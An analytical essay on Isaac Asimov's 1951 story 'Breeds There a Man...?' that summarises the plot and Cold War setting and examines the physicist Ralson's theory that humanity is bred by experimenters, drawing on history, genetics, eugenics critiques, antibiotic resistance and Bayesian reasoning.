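# Asimov's "Breeds There a Man...?" and the idea that humanity is an experiment

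## What happens in the story, and how did Asimov and his readers judge it?

"Breeds There a Man...?" is a science fiction story by the American writer Isaac Asimov (1920–1992). Its main character is a physicist who believes that unseen beings breed and study humanity much as we breed bacteria, and that anyone who works this out comes to want to die. Astounding Science Fiction, a New York monthly edited by John W. Campbell, published it in June 1951. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Asimov, Isaac*, Asimov had joined the Boston University School of Medicine in 1949 and became an associate professor of biochemistry there. This may help explain why the physicist thinks in terms of agar and penicillin.

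In a teaser above the first line, the magazine called the physicist's theory "highly improbable" but added that something "not quite human" seemed to be causing trouble. This gave readers in 1951 some reason to believe him before they began the story. Asimov was more careful and left the question open at the end.

### The plot

The story opens with a comic scene. A man who gives his name as John Smith walks into a police station and asks the sergeant to lock him up, because he wants to kill himself but does not want to die. The sergeant tells him this is not a crime and sends him away, so the man empties an inkwell over the police blotter, kicks the sergeant in the shins and gets his cell. Two telephone calls follow, the first from Oak Ridge, the atomic research centre in Tennessee, and the second from the head of the Atomic Energy Commission.

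The prisoner is Elwood Ralson, a nuclear physicist. His colleague Oswald Grant drives out with a federal inspector named Darrity to identify him. On the way, Grant explains that Ralson is not much of a mathematician but can turn other people's equations into working devices. When a problem has stopped a whole laboratory, Ralson looks at it, suggests something, and walks off without waiting to see whether it works, which it always does.

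Ralson goes to the sanitarium of Gottfried Blaustein, a psychiatrist. Blaustein first thinks the illness may be occupational, and he asks for the suicide figures among nuclear scientists, which Darrity brings. The rate is about four times normal, after allowing for age and social position, and much the same in Britain. Darrity wonders whether the Soviets have some sort of ray, but Blaustein thinks it more likely that the work puts peculiar strains on people. He also tracks down Thaddeus Milton, a historian who had laughed at Ralson when Ralson consulted him about the rise and fall of civilisations.

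Over several sessions, Ralson explains his belief that beings he calls the experimenters, who may live for thousands of years, are using Earth as a culture dish to study the genetics of intelligence. From time to time they breed a strain, a human population with one exceptional ability, which produces a "cultural spurt", a short burst of achievement in one place, such as Athens under Pericles. When a spurt has gone far enough, they end it with a war. Ralson thinks they bred the present strain for mechanical aptitude. It began in eighteenth-century England and has spread so widely that only an atomic war will end it. He compares his own wish to die to a ring of penicillin that a careful bacteriologist might lay around a dangerous culture. Just as the ring kills germs that spread too far without the bacteriologist having to notice, people whose thinking strays too near the truth begin to want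 to die.

Grant, meanwhile, has told Blaustein in confidence that a defence against the atomic bomb is theoretically possible. A force field, a wall of pure energy around a city, would run at low strength and switch to full power when it met the radiation from an approaching warhead. Nobody knows how to build one, and Grant is sure that only Ralson could find out in time. Blaustein thinks the whole world should be told immediately, but Grant answers that an enemy who heard of it might start a war before the defence was ready. Grant also warns that the Commission is considering putting Ralson back to work, cured or not, and Blaustein replies that this would kill Ralson.

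Blaustein gets his patient, Ralson, back to work by accepting the theory for the sake of argument. He says that bacteria can become resistant to penicillin, and that perhaps people have become resistant too. Older human strains were confined to one city and lasted a generation or two, while the current one has flourished for two centuries and covers the globe. If people can avoid using the bomb on each other, they may escape the dish before the slow-living experimenters notice. Ralson objects that everyone who works on a force field will die before it is complete. Blaustein replies that some may be immune and that they are trying anyway. Ralson agrees to help and asks that somebody watch him.

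The psychiatrist talks quite differently to Grant. He calls Ralson's beliefs delusions and looks for their origin in his life: at twelve Ralson saw his mother die in a road accident, his father died slowly of cancer, and he never got on with people whose minds were slower than his own. Blaustein suggests that such a man might find comfort in thinking the whole species contemptible. Still, to satisfy his own conscience in case Ralson is right, Blaustein wants Grant to have the other scientists watched and to house them at the laboratory, on the pretext of security.

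For two months Ralson lives in a corner of Grant's office. At night Grant leads him by the hand through the empty workshops to look at the experimental rigs. After half a dozen false starts, Ralson one day begins writing fast, demands that Grant fetch Blaustein, and forces his hand across the paper until he collapses. He says afterwards that he felt himself plunging deeper into the penicillin within thirty seconds of following up the decisive idea, which is how he knows the idea is correct.

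Ten of the institute's best people spend three nights on the almost illegible pages, each working alone. They arrive at one self-consistent reading, though Lowe, the most capable engineer left, cannot say why the device should work. A senior mechanic named Hal Ross takes charge of building it. He asks once what it is for, and Lowe tells him not to ask again. Ross also seems to be the man who dislikes the machine and calls it ugly and unnatural. The magazine prints Lowe's name there, but the sentence makes sense only if it refers to Ross.

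At the test, an iron ball slows as it swings through the air around the Field Projector, and on later swings it bounces off. At full power the Projector disappears inside a perfect mirrored hemisphere. Blaustein excitedly turns to tell Ralson, but Ralson has left and taken his own life in an empty office off the gallery. He was already wasting away, and Blaustein doubts that he would have lived another week. In his note, Ralson tells Blaustein not to worry about the human race, which has got out of the culture and is now beyond the experimenters' power to stop, but under his signature he has scrawled, "Provided enough men are penicillin-resistant."

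Grant pities Ralson for having died believing "all that trash". He then learns that Ross killed himself that same morning, before the test began. Ross had a wife, three children and no history of mental illness. Ralson died in Ross's office, but Ross had never spoken to him and knew nothing of his views. Blaustein says that scientists as a group may be resistant, since the sensitive ones leave the profession early, and asks how many other people are. Horrified, Grant asks Blaustein whether he believes Ralson, and Blaustein says he doesn't really know. Ralson had called the stars incubators, and the story ends with Blaustein looking up at them and the single word "Incubators?"

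### America in 1951

Asimov took most of this from the news. Congress had created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 to take over atomic research from the Army, and the first Soviet bomb test, in August 1949, had ended the American monopoly. In early 1950 the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who had worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, confessed to passing its secrets to Moscow, and President Truman announced that work on a hydrogen bomb would go ahead. All of this comes up in the dialogue. Darrity tells Blaustein that he once stood as close to Fuchs as he now stands to Blaustein, and says that the new project is bigger than the H-bomb. A policeman complains that things were fine while General Groves, the wartime head of the bomb project, was the only one who knew about it.

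The story's most detailed social observation is Grant's account of why physicists quit. He says they cannot talk about their work, must submit their papers to the Commission, and hold their conferences behind locked doors. One man left because he heard the screams of Hiroshima whenever he put out the light, and he became a clerk in a haberdashery. But because congressmen fund what looks expensive, Grant's own office has walnut furniture and windows on three sides.

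Real physicists had the same mixed feelings, to judge from *An End to History* (1977), an essay in The Johns Hopkins Magazine on science fiction after the bomb. The war had brought scientists money and standing, but also government control, loyalty tests and a widespread sense that something was wrong. The essay quotes a song by the physicist Arthur Roberts that circulated privately in the late 1940s. It begins by envying the physicist of 1947 his budget, then mentions the FBI's approval, and ends with him wondering how long it would take to learn about butterflies. Campbell had been encouraging scientists to write for him since before the war, and the essay argues that fiction let them express anxieties that their public spokesmen, who needed funds, kept quiet about. Ralson's story fits that description well, although the essay's argument does not depend on it.

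### The title, the forerunners and the reprints

The title puns on the line "Breathes there the man, with soul so dead" from Walter Scott's poem *The Lay of the Last Minstrel* (1805). Scott asks whether any man's soul is so dead that he has never called a country his native land. Asimov changed "breathes" to "breeds," and the allusion is ironic because, if Ralson is right, the Earth does not belong to us.

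Others had thought of that before. Charles Fort, an American collector of unexplained reports, wrote in *The Book of the Damned* (1919), "I think we're property." Eric Frank Russell turned Fort's remark into a novel, *Sinister Barrier* (1939), in which scientists die soon after they discover humanity's invisible owners. (Russell also wrote the lead story in the issue that carried "Breeds There a Man...?".) Theodore Sturgeon's "Microcosmic God", which Campbell published in 1941, tells a similar story from the experimenter's point of view. A biochemist breeds a race of tiny, fast-living creatures, sets them problems and kills many of them to get results, and they eventually produce a shield that nothing can penetrate. Asimov had a story in the same issue as Sturgeon's, so he can hardly have missed it. He added the point of view of the experiment's subjects and a barrier that works without anyone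 attending to it.

The story soon appeared in a book, August Derleth's 1952 anthology *Beachheads in Space*. Author Wars' *Breeds There a Man...?*, an online bibliography, lists further editions of that anthology in 1954 and 1957 and another Derleth anthology, *From Other Worlds*, in 1964. Asimov's own collections *Through a Glass, Clearly* (1967) and *Nightfall and Other Stories* (1969) also included the story. SFADB's *Isaac Asimov Titles*, an index of anthologies, lists it in *Analog: Writers' Choice, Volume II* (1984) and in a 1985 volume of stories from 1951 that Asimov edited with Martin H. Greenberg. *The Edge of Tomorrow* reprinted it in 1985 and Asimov's *Robot Dreams* in 1986.

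### What Asimov and others thought of it

Asimov liked the story. In a note for the 1969 collection, he said he had avoided writing about current events until he found a way to do it without becoming "a minion of the headlines". He thought he had succeeded because the story, though topical, was as much science fiction in 1969 as it had been in 1951. In his memoir *In Memory Yet Green* (1979), he called it "a particularly good story" and said he did not usually write about the near future and its current problems.

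By 1986 Asimov was harder on the science. His introduction to *Robot Dreams* cheerfully reviews which of his predictions were right and wrong, and counts this story among the wrong ones. He wrote that he had given the impression that a defence against the bomb was perhaps a few years off, when real discussion of one did not begin until the 1980s. His shield was also "purely static", a passive barrier, while the planners of the 1980s wanted X-ray lasers that would shoot missiles down soon after launch. He doubted that the lasers would work either, but thought them considerably more advanced than his own "foolish speculation".

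Asimov misremembered some details. He says he did not date the story, but Grant tells Darrity that Ralson took his doctorate in 1943, and Darrity works out that this was eight years ago. He also says he wrote it before anyone had invented the H-bomb. That is fair, since the United States first tested one at full scale in November 1952, but his characters already know the bomb by name. He was also too harsh about the timing of his forecast. The United States and the Soviet Union were both working on missile defences in the 1960s and limited them by treaty in 1972, so he was off by ten or fifteen years, not thirty.

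None of this contradicts what Asimov had said in 1969. His 1986 judgment is about a gadget, and in the same introduction he argues that readers forgive outdated science when the story is good.

The astronomer Carl Sagan discussed the story in the New York Times on 28 May 1978, in an article about the science fiction he had grown up with. He counted it among the rare stories that combine a standard theme of the genre with "a deep human sensitivity", and he praised its insight into the stress and isolation of many of the best theoretical scientists. Ralson is an odd example of a theorist, since Grant says that his gift is for engineering, but he is certainly isolated. He tells Blaustein that he walks out on his colleagues because he cannot bear to watch them puzzle over what is obvious to him.

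Other readers have been less enthusiastic. A reviewer who has covered Asimov's stories one by one online rates this one good but not excellent. He is not sure why, but suggests that it may be because the psychiatrist and the government agent come close to stereotype, the subject is gloomy, and there is rather a lot of early Cold War paranoia. The complaint about stereotypes is fair, and Asimov half admits it when he writes that Blaustein, the psychiatrist, lacks only a goatee to be the layman's caricature of his profession. RexLegendi, in *Review of 'Nightfall and Other Stories'*, gave the whole 1969 collection three stars. Having read *I, Robot*, he expected stories about machines, but found that most had more to do with biology or psychology.

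## Does Ralson's case that humanity was bred hold up?

Ralson tells Blaustein that every star is an incubator that keeps its planets at a chosen temperature, and that every planet is a culture with its own nutrients and forms of life. In his theory, the experimenters turned the Sun up or down as needed, growing dinosaurs on Earth in a warm, wet age and people among the glaciers. The laws of nature are only physicists' guesses about conditions that the experimenters impose. He suggests that bacteria may make similar guesses, with theories in which clashing light bulbs create strings of Petri dishes.

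According to Ralson, the purpose of the experiment is to study genetics. Biologists cross red-eyed and white-eyed fruit flies to learn the general rules of inheritance, not because they care about eye colour. In the same way, the experimenters breed people for musical or scientific ability without caring about music or science. Ralson does not know how they start the wars that sterilise a finished culture, just as germs on a surgical instrument do not know where the heat that kills them comes from.

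Ralson is wrong about the Sun. It has brightened by roughly one per cent since the age of the dinosaurs, while the Earth has cooled. The dinosaurs' world was warm mainly because the air held more carbon dioxide, and the ice ages follow small cycles in the Earth's orbit. The rest of his case is harder to test, because he lets the experimenters control anything. If they can set every law of nature, no result in physics could count against them. His case therefore depends on three arguments from history and biology.

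### Cultural spurts and wars

Ralson begins with Athens, a city of 30,000 free men that produced, in two generations, enough first-rate artists and writers to supply a nation of millions for a century. He adds Medici Florence, Elizabethan England, Cordova under its emirs, and the social reformers of Israel in the eighth and seventh centuries BC. He says a war ended, or at least accompanied, each of these spurts.

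Milton, the historian, told Ralson that spurts of achievement only look sudden. Egypt and Sumer grew out of earlier societies that had been developing for a long time, and the Athens of Pericles grew out of a less accomplished Athens. Ralson asked why a still greater Athens had not followed. Milton blamed a plague and the long war with Sparta, which Ralson took as confirmation. Milton also thought that danger stimulates achievement. The Dutch had their great artists, statesmen and explorers in the early seventeenth century, when they were fighting Spain for survival, and they declined once they were safe. Ralson replied that this confuses cause and effect, because a people first shows too much ability and a war then becomes necessary to stop it.

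Milton's view resembles that of Arnold Toynbee, the British historian whose *A Study of History* began to appear in 1934, and Blaustein mentions that he has read Toynbee. In Toynbee's theory of "challenge and response", a society runs into a difficulty, such as poor soil or a hostile neighbour, and a creative minority finds a way to deal with it, which everyone else copies. Too little difficulty leaves the society stagnant, and too much crushes it. The society keeps growing as long as each solution leads to a new challenge that it can also meet, and it stops growing when the leading minority stops creating and merely rules.

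Ralson was not alone in connecting the rise and fall of civilisations with the bomb. Toynbee was a celebrity by 1951, and Ensel's *Debating Toynbee after the Holocaust* describes a BBC radio debate of January 1948 in which Toynbee warned that humanity had learned to split the atom and might destroy itself by doing so. His opponent, the Dutch historian Pieter Geyl, distrusted grand schemes like Toynbee's and thought the future uncertain.

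Toynbee and Ralson predict different orders of events. If danger stimulates achievement, as Toynbee holds, the danger should come first and the achievement should fade when it passes. If experimenters are cutting strains short, as Ralson holds, the achievement should come first and the greatest spurts should bring on the most destructive wars. A fair test would start from a list of spurts drawn up without looking at the dates of wars, and would include places that had no spurt. Ralson instead picked cases whose endings he already knew, in places where war was so common that he was almost certain to find one.

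Even so, his examples fit his theory badly. The Persian invasions of 490 and 480 BC came before the age of Pericles, which fits Toynbee's view instead. The war with Sparta, from 431 to 404 BC, fits Ralson's better, but Plato, Aristotle, Demosthenes and the sculptor Praxiteles all worked in Athens in the century after it. Elizabeth I died in 1603, civil war did not reach England until 1642, and the country then produced Newton. Cordova is Ralson's best example, since a civil war that began in 1009 destroyed the caliphate that the emirate had become. But the Scottish Enlightenment faded without a war on Scottish soil, and the Thirty Years' War ruined much of Germany, which had no flowering comparable to that of Athens for the war to end.

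Milton's Dutch example has problems too. The Dutch made peace with Spain in 1648, but they fought England three times in the next 26 years and nearly lost their country to France in 1672, so they were hardly safe when their decline began. Toynbee's rule is also hard to disprove, because he can blame any failure on too much challenge or too little. Political freedom may matter more than danger. In European cities between the eleventh and nineteenth centuries, births of famous artists, scholars and inventors tended to rise after a city became self-governing, while growth in population or wages made little difference.

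Ralson may still be right that achievement sometimes leads to war. Thucydides, who served as a general in the war between Athens and Sparta, thought that the growing power of Athens had frightened Sparta into fighting. But if he was right, Spartan fear explains the war without any need for experimenters.

### Intelligence and long life

Ralson's second argument is that intelligence is a poor way to survive. He says we think highly of it because we have it, whereas a Tyrannosaurus would have chosen size and strength, with better reason. In his examples, the clever elephant does worse than the sparrow, the dog needs human protection while the housefly thrives despite people's efforts to kill it, and baboons do best among the primates because of their canine teeth. Milton laughed aloud when Ralson told him that an animal with only intelligence in its favour should not rule the Earth, so somebody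 must have arranged it.

Sparrows outnumber elephants mainly because they are small, eat little and breed fast. Natural selection works on differences within a species, so what matters is whether cleverer early humans left more surviving children than their neighbours. Biologists have proposed several reasons why they might have, including tools, cooking, cooperation and learning from one another, and still argue about which mattered most. Ralson is right that intelligence doesn't guarantee success. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, and the Neanderthals died out with brains as large as ours. But even if our success was a fluke, only a clever species could ask how it came about. An asteroid killed most of the dinosaurs, rather than any defect of their own, and sparrows are descended from the survivors.

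The same issue of Astounding Science Fiction contains a much better argument from improbability. Campbell points out in his editorial that oxygen combines with almost everything, so a planet's rocks should absorb it and leave none free in the air. The Earth has plenty because living things keep releasing more. Campbell could point to those living things, but Ralson has no independent evidence of a breeder and infers one from his own surprise.

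His third argument is that humans mature later than any other great ape and live twice as long, even compared with the gorilla, which outweighs them. He thinks somebody bred us to live a little longer to make our life cycle a more convenient length. The comparison is about right, since the oldest known gorillas and chimpanzees lived into their sixties or slightly beyond, and the oldest known person reached 122. But Ralson is wrong to call primates short-lived, because most of them live long for mammals of their size. Animals that face little risk of being killed as adults can evolve to grow and age slowly. Human hunter-gatherers take nearly twenty years to learn to feed themselves and then produce surplus food for decades, and grandmothers past childbearing help to feed their grandchildren. Biologists disagree about how much each of these two factors contributed to our lifespan, but both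 would favour long lives without any breeder.

The argument also clashes with what Ralson says about genetics. Geneticists like fruit flies because they breed quickly, and he jokes that it is a pity we have no race of people who reproduce every week. By that reasoning, a breeder ought to want our lives shorter. If the experimenters live 5,000 years, a human generation of 25 years would feel to them like five months does to us, while a fruit fly needs only about two weeks. Ralson might answer with the phrase he is shouting when the orderly comes for him, that a thousand years is a day. On that scale a human generation lasts 36 minutes, close to that of bacteria in a good broth. But bacteriologists do not breed longer-lived bacteria for their own convenience.

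### What it would take to breed an Athens

Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor who writes about the biosciences, complained in a 2013 post for Stanford Law School's *Biosci Fi* series that the story contains no bioscience and only borrows a method of microbiological research as an analogy. He found this curious because Asimov had a doctorate in biochemistry. The criticism is a little harsh, since bacterial resistance to penicillin is real biology and Blaustein makes good use of it. But Greely is right about the breeding, because Asimov never asks how strictly the experimenters would have to select or how long they would need.

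Breeders of plants and animals have a formula for this, known as the breeder's equation:

R = h²S

The selection differential, S, is how far the parents' average exceeds the average of their whole generation. The heritability, h², is the share of a trait's variation that comes from genetic differences parents reliably pass on. The response, R, is how far the children's average exceeds the average of their parents' whole generation.

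If artistic ability follows a bell curve with a heritability of 0.5 (nobody knows the real figure for ancient Athens), and each generation's parents average one standard deviation above the mean, then R = 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, a gain of half a standard deviation per generation. After two generations the average has risen by a whole standard deviation, so a level of ability that was three standard deviations above average is now only two above. About 0.13% of people exceed three standard deviations and about 2.3% exceed two, so in a population of 30,000 the number above that level rises from 40 to about 680.

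That is seventeen times as many exceptional people in the two generations Ralson allows for Athens, so the arithmetic does not rule out his claim.

The difficulty is in arranging the matings. If the experimenters simply bar everyone below a certain level from having children, they must bar 62% of each sex. To keep the population steady, each remaining mother must raise more than five children to adulthood. Since perhaps half of all children in the ancient world died young, she would have to bear ten or eleven. Gentler selection would be easier to hide but much slower. With parents only a fifth of a standard deviation above average, the same gain would take ten generations, or about 250 years.

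No surviving record suggests anything like this, although Athenians often argued in court about marriages and heirs. The closest is a citizenship law that Pericles passed in 451 BC. Rood (2026), in *Francis Galton and William Bateson on Classical Athens*, explains that the law limited citizenship to people with two Athenian parents and carried no penalty for marrying a foreigner. The law took no account of ability, and it came too late to account for Sophocles, Phidias and Socrates, who were already alive.

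The end of the spurt is even harder to explain by breeding than the beginning. When selection raises a population's average, the gain remains after the selection stops. If a war killed half the Athenians at random, the other half would be just as gifted, and exceptional people would still be seventeen times as common among their grandchildren as before the breeding began. A culture can collapse much faster because it depends on money, teachers and audiences.

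The industrial strain spread too fast to have been inherited. Japan industrialised within about two generations of 1868 by importing machines and engineers, and didn't need English ancestry to do so. Blaustein calls the strain "very infective", which describes how people learn from each other but not how they inherit traits.

### The debt to eugenics

The idea that breeding could explain Athens was more than eighty years old when Asimov used it. Francis Galton, the Victorian statistician who coined the word "eugenics", wanted people to breed humans deliberately, as Ralson's experimenters do. In an 1865 article, Galton wrote that breeding for the highest intellect need not produce a sterile or feeble race. He also regretted that almost every young genius in the Middle Ages had been drawn into a celibate clergy.

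Four years later, in *Hereditary Genius*, Galton put the average ability of the Athenians "very nearly two grades higher than our own". He thought this gap was about as large as the one he claimed between the British and Africans. Each of his grades is roughly seven-tenths of a standard deviation, so his gap is larger than the one in the calculation above. Part of his evidence was a comparison between the serious plays Athenians watched and the books his countrymen bought at railway stations.

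Galton did not think anyone had planned this. According to Rood, he believed that Athens attracted able immigrants and bored the rest, and later declined because its people avoided marriage and the quality of newcomers fell. William Bateson, the biologist who coined the word "genetics", came closer to Ralson's way of talking. In a 1914 address in Sydney, he compared the Athenians to a poultry breeder's thoroughbred game fowls, which lose their character within ten years if a few stray birds get in. The strays stood for the foreigners and freed slaves whom the reformer Cleisthenes had admitted to citizenship in about 507 BC. Bateson saw that a breeding theory has to explain the fall of Athens as well as its rise, but the city's great age came after the reforms he blamed.

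Others objected at the time. Karl Pearson, Galton's biographer and in many ways his follower, complained that Galton's account of Athens consisted of impressions without evidence. The historian Alfred Zimmern, whom Bateson consulted before his trip and then ignored, thought that marriages with foreigners had always been rare and that Athens owed more to environment than to heredity. Zimmern had written in 1911 that we owe the Parthenon sculptures both to Phidias and to a society that knew how to use him. Rood adds that Galton ignored the non-Athenians who flourished in the city, such as Aristotle, and that the surviving record favours Athens.

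Ralson also draws on the Jukes and the Kallikaks, two American families whose supposed feeble-mindedness he mentions together with the haemophilia of Queen Victoria's descendants. He says that people learn about them in high-school biology, which was true when Asimov was at school. The haemophilia example is sound genetics, since a fault in a single gene causes the disease, but the family studies are unsound. Richard Dugdale, who described the Jukes in 1877 as a New York family full of paupers and criminals, gave a good deal of weight to their surroundings, but later eugenicists blamed the family's heredity.

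Ralson's only evidence to Blaustein that anyone had followed a mental trait through human families came from family studies such as the psychologist Henry Goddard's. In 1912 Goddard traced two lines of descent from a soldier he called Martin Kallikak, a respectable line through his wife and a degenerate one through a tavern girl. Goddard's fieldworkers judged the living on short visits and the dead on hearsay, and he made no serious attempt to separate heredity from poverty. Genealogists later concluded that the founder of the degenerate line was not the soldier's son. By then, such studies had helped to justify laws under which American states sterilised more than 60,000 people.

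## Do the deaths in the story show that Ralson was right?

Ralson's arguments from history and biology are weak, but the plot gives him some evidence. The penicillin ring would explain the fourfold suicide rate among nuclear scientists, his own collapse and death, and the death of Hal Ross, who built the machine.

### The penicillin ring

Ralson imagines dangerous germs starting in the middle of a dish of agar, the jelly on which laboratories grow bacteria. A ring of agar further out contains penicillin, which makes growing bacteria burst by stopping them from building sound cell walls. The germs multiply and spread outwards, and those that reach the ring die whether or not anyone is watching.

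People spread by thinking, and the wish to die that they meet at the ring acts slowly but is hard to resist. Ralson can therefore tell Blaustein, without contradicting himself, that he doesn't want to die but must.

Ralson calls the ring "purely automatic", and on that account it kills people who come to understand what humanity is. After his collapse he says instead that the experimenters don't want a force field, which would make building one the danger. Ross knew nothing of Ralson's theory, so he should have been safe if only understanding kills. The suicides among other nuclear scientists are hard to explain on either account. Few of them can have been thinking about the meaning of existence, and many had presumably worked on the bomb, which the experimenters need in order to end the culture.

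Ralson could reply that the experimenters designed the ring in advance to react to work on force fields. He would need this reply because he felt the penicillin within thirty seconds of following up his idea. If a thousand years is a day to the experimenters, thirty seconds for us is less than a ten-thousandth of a second for them, too short for anyone to notice an idea and punish it. But a ring that reacts to a particular idea is not much like penicillin, which kills growing bacteria whatever they are doing.

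### Have people become resistant?

Blaustein replies to Ralson that people may have become resistant to the ring, as bacteria do to penicillin. He points to how long the industrial strain of humanity has lasted and how far it has spread. He adds that people who campaign against atomic war don't kill themselves, although they are trying to prevent what Ralson expects to finish us.

He is right about bacteria, as later experiments have shown. *In Vitro Resistance-Predicting Studies and In Vitro Resistance-Related Parameters* describes a giant dish, 120 by 60 centimetres, in which bacteria start in a zone without any drug. When they have used up the food there, resistant mutants move into the next zone, which has food and antibiotic. In *Beta-lactamase dependent and independent evolutionary paths to high-level ampicillin resistance*, researchers used such a dish to test *E. coli* against ampicillin,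 a close relative of penicillin. The drug zones ranged from 2 to 250 times the dose that stops the original strain. The bacteria reached the strongest zone within nine days, and some of them became able to withstand more than 400 times the dose that their ancestors could.

That dish made escape fairly easy because each zone was only five times as strong as the one before, so a slightly resistant mutant could survive in the next zone. A ring that went straight to the full dose would be harder to cross.

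Time is a bigger problem for Blaustein. Bacteria can go through hundreds of generations in nine days, while people have had about eight since the Industrial Revolution began. Resistance also spreads only if the ring kills many of those who lack it before they have children. Suppose 1% of people start out resistant and pass this on, and the ring kills 1% of sensitive people young. That is roughly the share of people who die by suicide from any cause. After eight generations, the resistant share would have risen from 1% to about 1.08%. Blaustein could more plausibly say that the experimenters accidentally bred resistance into us along with mechanical aptitude.

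He also argues that the experimenters are too slow to stop us. If a thousand years is one day to them, the two centuries of the industrial strain have lasted 4.8 hours, and a bacteriologist might easily leave a dish alone for that long. But Ralson thinks they stopped Athens after two generations, or about 50 years, which is only an hour and twelve minutes on the same scale.

By the end Blaustein is less hopeful. Grant tells him that no scientist on the project has shown any uneasiness, and Blaustein answers that the sensitive ones probably left the profession long ago. If one person in ten is sensitive and nine out of ten sensitive people give up physics early, then of every 1,000 who start, 10 sensitive people and 900 resistant ones remain. About 1% of working physicists are then sensitive, compared with about 10% of everybody else, so Grant can learn very little about mechanics or farmers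 from his colleagues' good health. Ross had no degree and had not gone through this selection.

This is sound reasoning about samples, and it makes the ending frightening, because a country that wants a Field Projector around every city will need thousands of people like Ross. But it fits poorly with the suicide figures. If physicists are unusually resistant and still die at four times the normal rate, Blaustein also has to assume that they are exposed to far more penicillin than anyone else.

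### Blaustein's diagnosis

Blaustein tells Grant that Ralson's contempt for people comes from his losses and his loneliness, an explanation that doesn't require experimenters. Others found Ralson's air of superiority strange or laughable, which made it more important to him to prove how miserable they were, and a theory that reduces people to germs does that very well. On this account, Ralson wants to die so that he no longer belongs to a species he has come to despise.

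Blaustein offers this as a guess and says that finding the real cause might take years of analysis. Parts of this explanation are dated. A psychiatrist today would probably begin with severe depression, which can cause both a wish to die and delusions that seem to justify it. In that case, the wish may have come first, and the theory was Ralson's way of explaining it. Grant remembers Ralson sitting at his desk for weeks without answering anyone, which would fit depression, but he doesn't say whether these spells began before the theory.

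Ralson's unhappy childhood makes his collapse poor evidence for his theory, though it doesn't show that the theory is false. Before he went back to work, he was sure that building a force field meant death, and a man who believes that may well break down when he finds the answer. His theory and his illness both predict the collapse, so it doesn't favor either explanation. The machine's success doesn't support the theory much, because Ralson's technical hunches had always worked.

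The suicide rate is better evidence. The investigators compared the whole profession with the general population and allowed for age, social status and economic class. But Darrity doesn't say how many scientists died. If there were 2,000 American nuclear scientists and the normal rate was 12 suicides per 100,000 people a year, there would normally be one or two deaths in six years, and about six at four times that rate. It is just possible that six deaths were due to chance, but the rate among British nuclear scientists is much the same, which makes chance unlikely.

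Secrecy, guilt over Hiroshima and constant pressure could also raise the suicide rate among atomic researchers. To distinguish this strain from Ralson's "penicillin", Darrity would need figures for people whose work was just as secret but unrelated to atoms, such as codebreakers, and for astronomers, who thought about the universe all day and were free to talk about it. Strain should raise the rate among codebreakers, and a penicillin ring around the meaning of existence should raise it among astronomers. Darrity says that only atomic researchers are affected, but he doesn't say which other professions he checked.

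### How much does Ross's death prove?

Ross is the hardest case for Blaustein's diagnosis, because he never spoke to Ralson and had no history of mental illness. His death may still be a coincidence. Bayes' theorem gives a way to work out how much it should count:

odds after the death = odds before × (chance of the death if Ralson is right ÷ chance if he is wrong)

This calculation assumes that the odds on Ralson's theory start at one in a million, that the ordinary suicide rate is again 12 per 100,000 a year, and that a death like Ross's has a 10% chance of happening if Ralson is right. The ordinary chance that Ross would take his own life on that day is 0.00012 ÷ 365, or about one in three million. Dividing 10% by this chance shows that the death is roughly 300,000 times as likely if Ralson is right. The odds on his theory therefore rise from one in a million to 0.3 to 1, a probability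 of about 23%, which gives Blaustein good reason to worry.

But nobody had picked out Ross or that day beforehand. If Lowe or a guard had died instead, or if Ross had died a month earlier, Darrity could have brought much the same news. Suppose the project employs 500 people and any suicide during 100 days of work would have seemed just as sinister. The ordinary chance of at least one is about 500 × 100 × 0.00012 ÷ 365, or 1.6%. Dividing 10% by 1.6% gives about 6, so the odds rise only to six in a million.

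The figure of 300,000 is correct only if Ralson's theory gives a 10% chance that Ross will die on the day of the test, and neither Ross nor the day is part of the theory. If it gives a 10% chance of a death among 500 people in 100 days, spread evenly, then Ross's chance of dying on that day is 10% ÷ 50,000, or two in a million, which is again about six times the ordinary chance.

Ralson's defenders could fairly object that his theory gives some indication of who is in danger. He warned that a force field would kill the people who built it, and Ross was much closer to the machine than a typist would have been. If only Grant, Ross and the ten people who read Ralson's notes count, the multiplier over the same 100 days is about 250, and the odds reach one in 4,000. But Ralson had said that all of them would die, and eleven of the twelve did not. Ross had also stopped sleeping. If the strain of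 the project made everyone on it four times as likely to die, the multiplier of 6 falls to about 1.6.

In the Astounding Science Fiction text, Darrity says his people looked for a link between Ross and the test and found none. After Ralson's death he says, "Only now there seems to be a connection." But Ralson's death adds little evidence for one, since Blaustein had given him less than a week to live.

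People make the same mistake with real deaths. A list that circulated in Britain named 25 scientists and engineers linked to the defence company GEC-Marconi who had died between 1982 and 1990. Some had worked on the American missile shield that Asimov compared with the one in his story. Another list, in the spring of 2026, named eleven dead or missing Americans. PolitiFact tracked 14 names from posts about such cases and reported that the FBI and a congressional committee were looking for connections. The people who made the list were looking for ties to nuclear and aerospace laboratories, and California and New Mexico have some of the largest. That would explain why four cases were in each state, a pattern that deepened the mystery according to Axios' *What to know about the missing scientists alarming Congress* (2026).

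Michael Shermer pointed out in Skeptic's *The Mystery of Missing and Dead Scientists, Explained* (2026) that the category kept being widened to include new deaths that didn't fit it, and that nobody was counting the scientists in the same fields who were alive and well. heise online's *Eleven dead researchers, a supposed pattern* calculates that some 600 people in a workforce of about 50,000 would die in three years. Comparing eleven with 600 is a little unfair, since the list favours strange deaths over ordinary ones. But at a suicide rate of 12 per 100,000 a year, about 18 suicides alone would be expected in that workforce over three years, and heise online found only four clear suicides and murders combined among the eleven. Some people also added several Chinese AI researchers to the list and cited Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, in which aliens eliminate leading scientists.

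### Could anything prove Ralson wrong?

Ralson's theory can explain either outcome for someone who works on the force field, since he can attribute a death to the ring and call a survivor resistant. When Blaustein says he now knows the whole theory and has no wish to die, Ralson answers that Blaustein would have to believe it with all his insides. The theory can also explain both an atomic war, which the experimenters would have arranged, and the absence of one, which would mean we had escaped.

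The philosopher Karl Popper criticized theories of this kind in a 1953 lecture, and two of his targets were the psychological schools of Freud and Adler. He imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life to save the child, and he thought followers of either school could explain both men's behavior equally well. Blaustein's diagnosis has some of the same weakness. If Ralson had been cheerful and sociable, a determined analyst could have said he was compensating for his childhood in a different way.

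Bacteriologists can measure resistance separately from the event they want to explain. They put a paper disc containing an antibiotic on a dish covered with bacteria and measure the area around it where nothing grows. Ralson has no such test for people, so when he calls someone resistant, he means only that the person is still alive.

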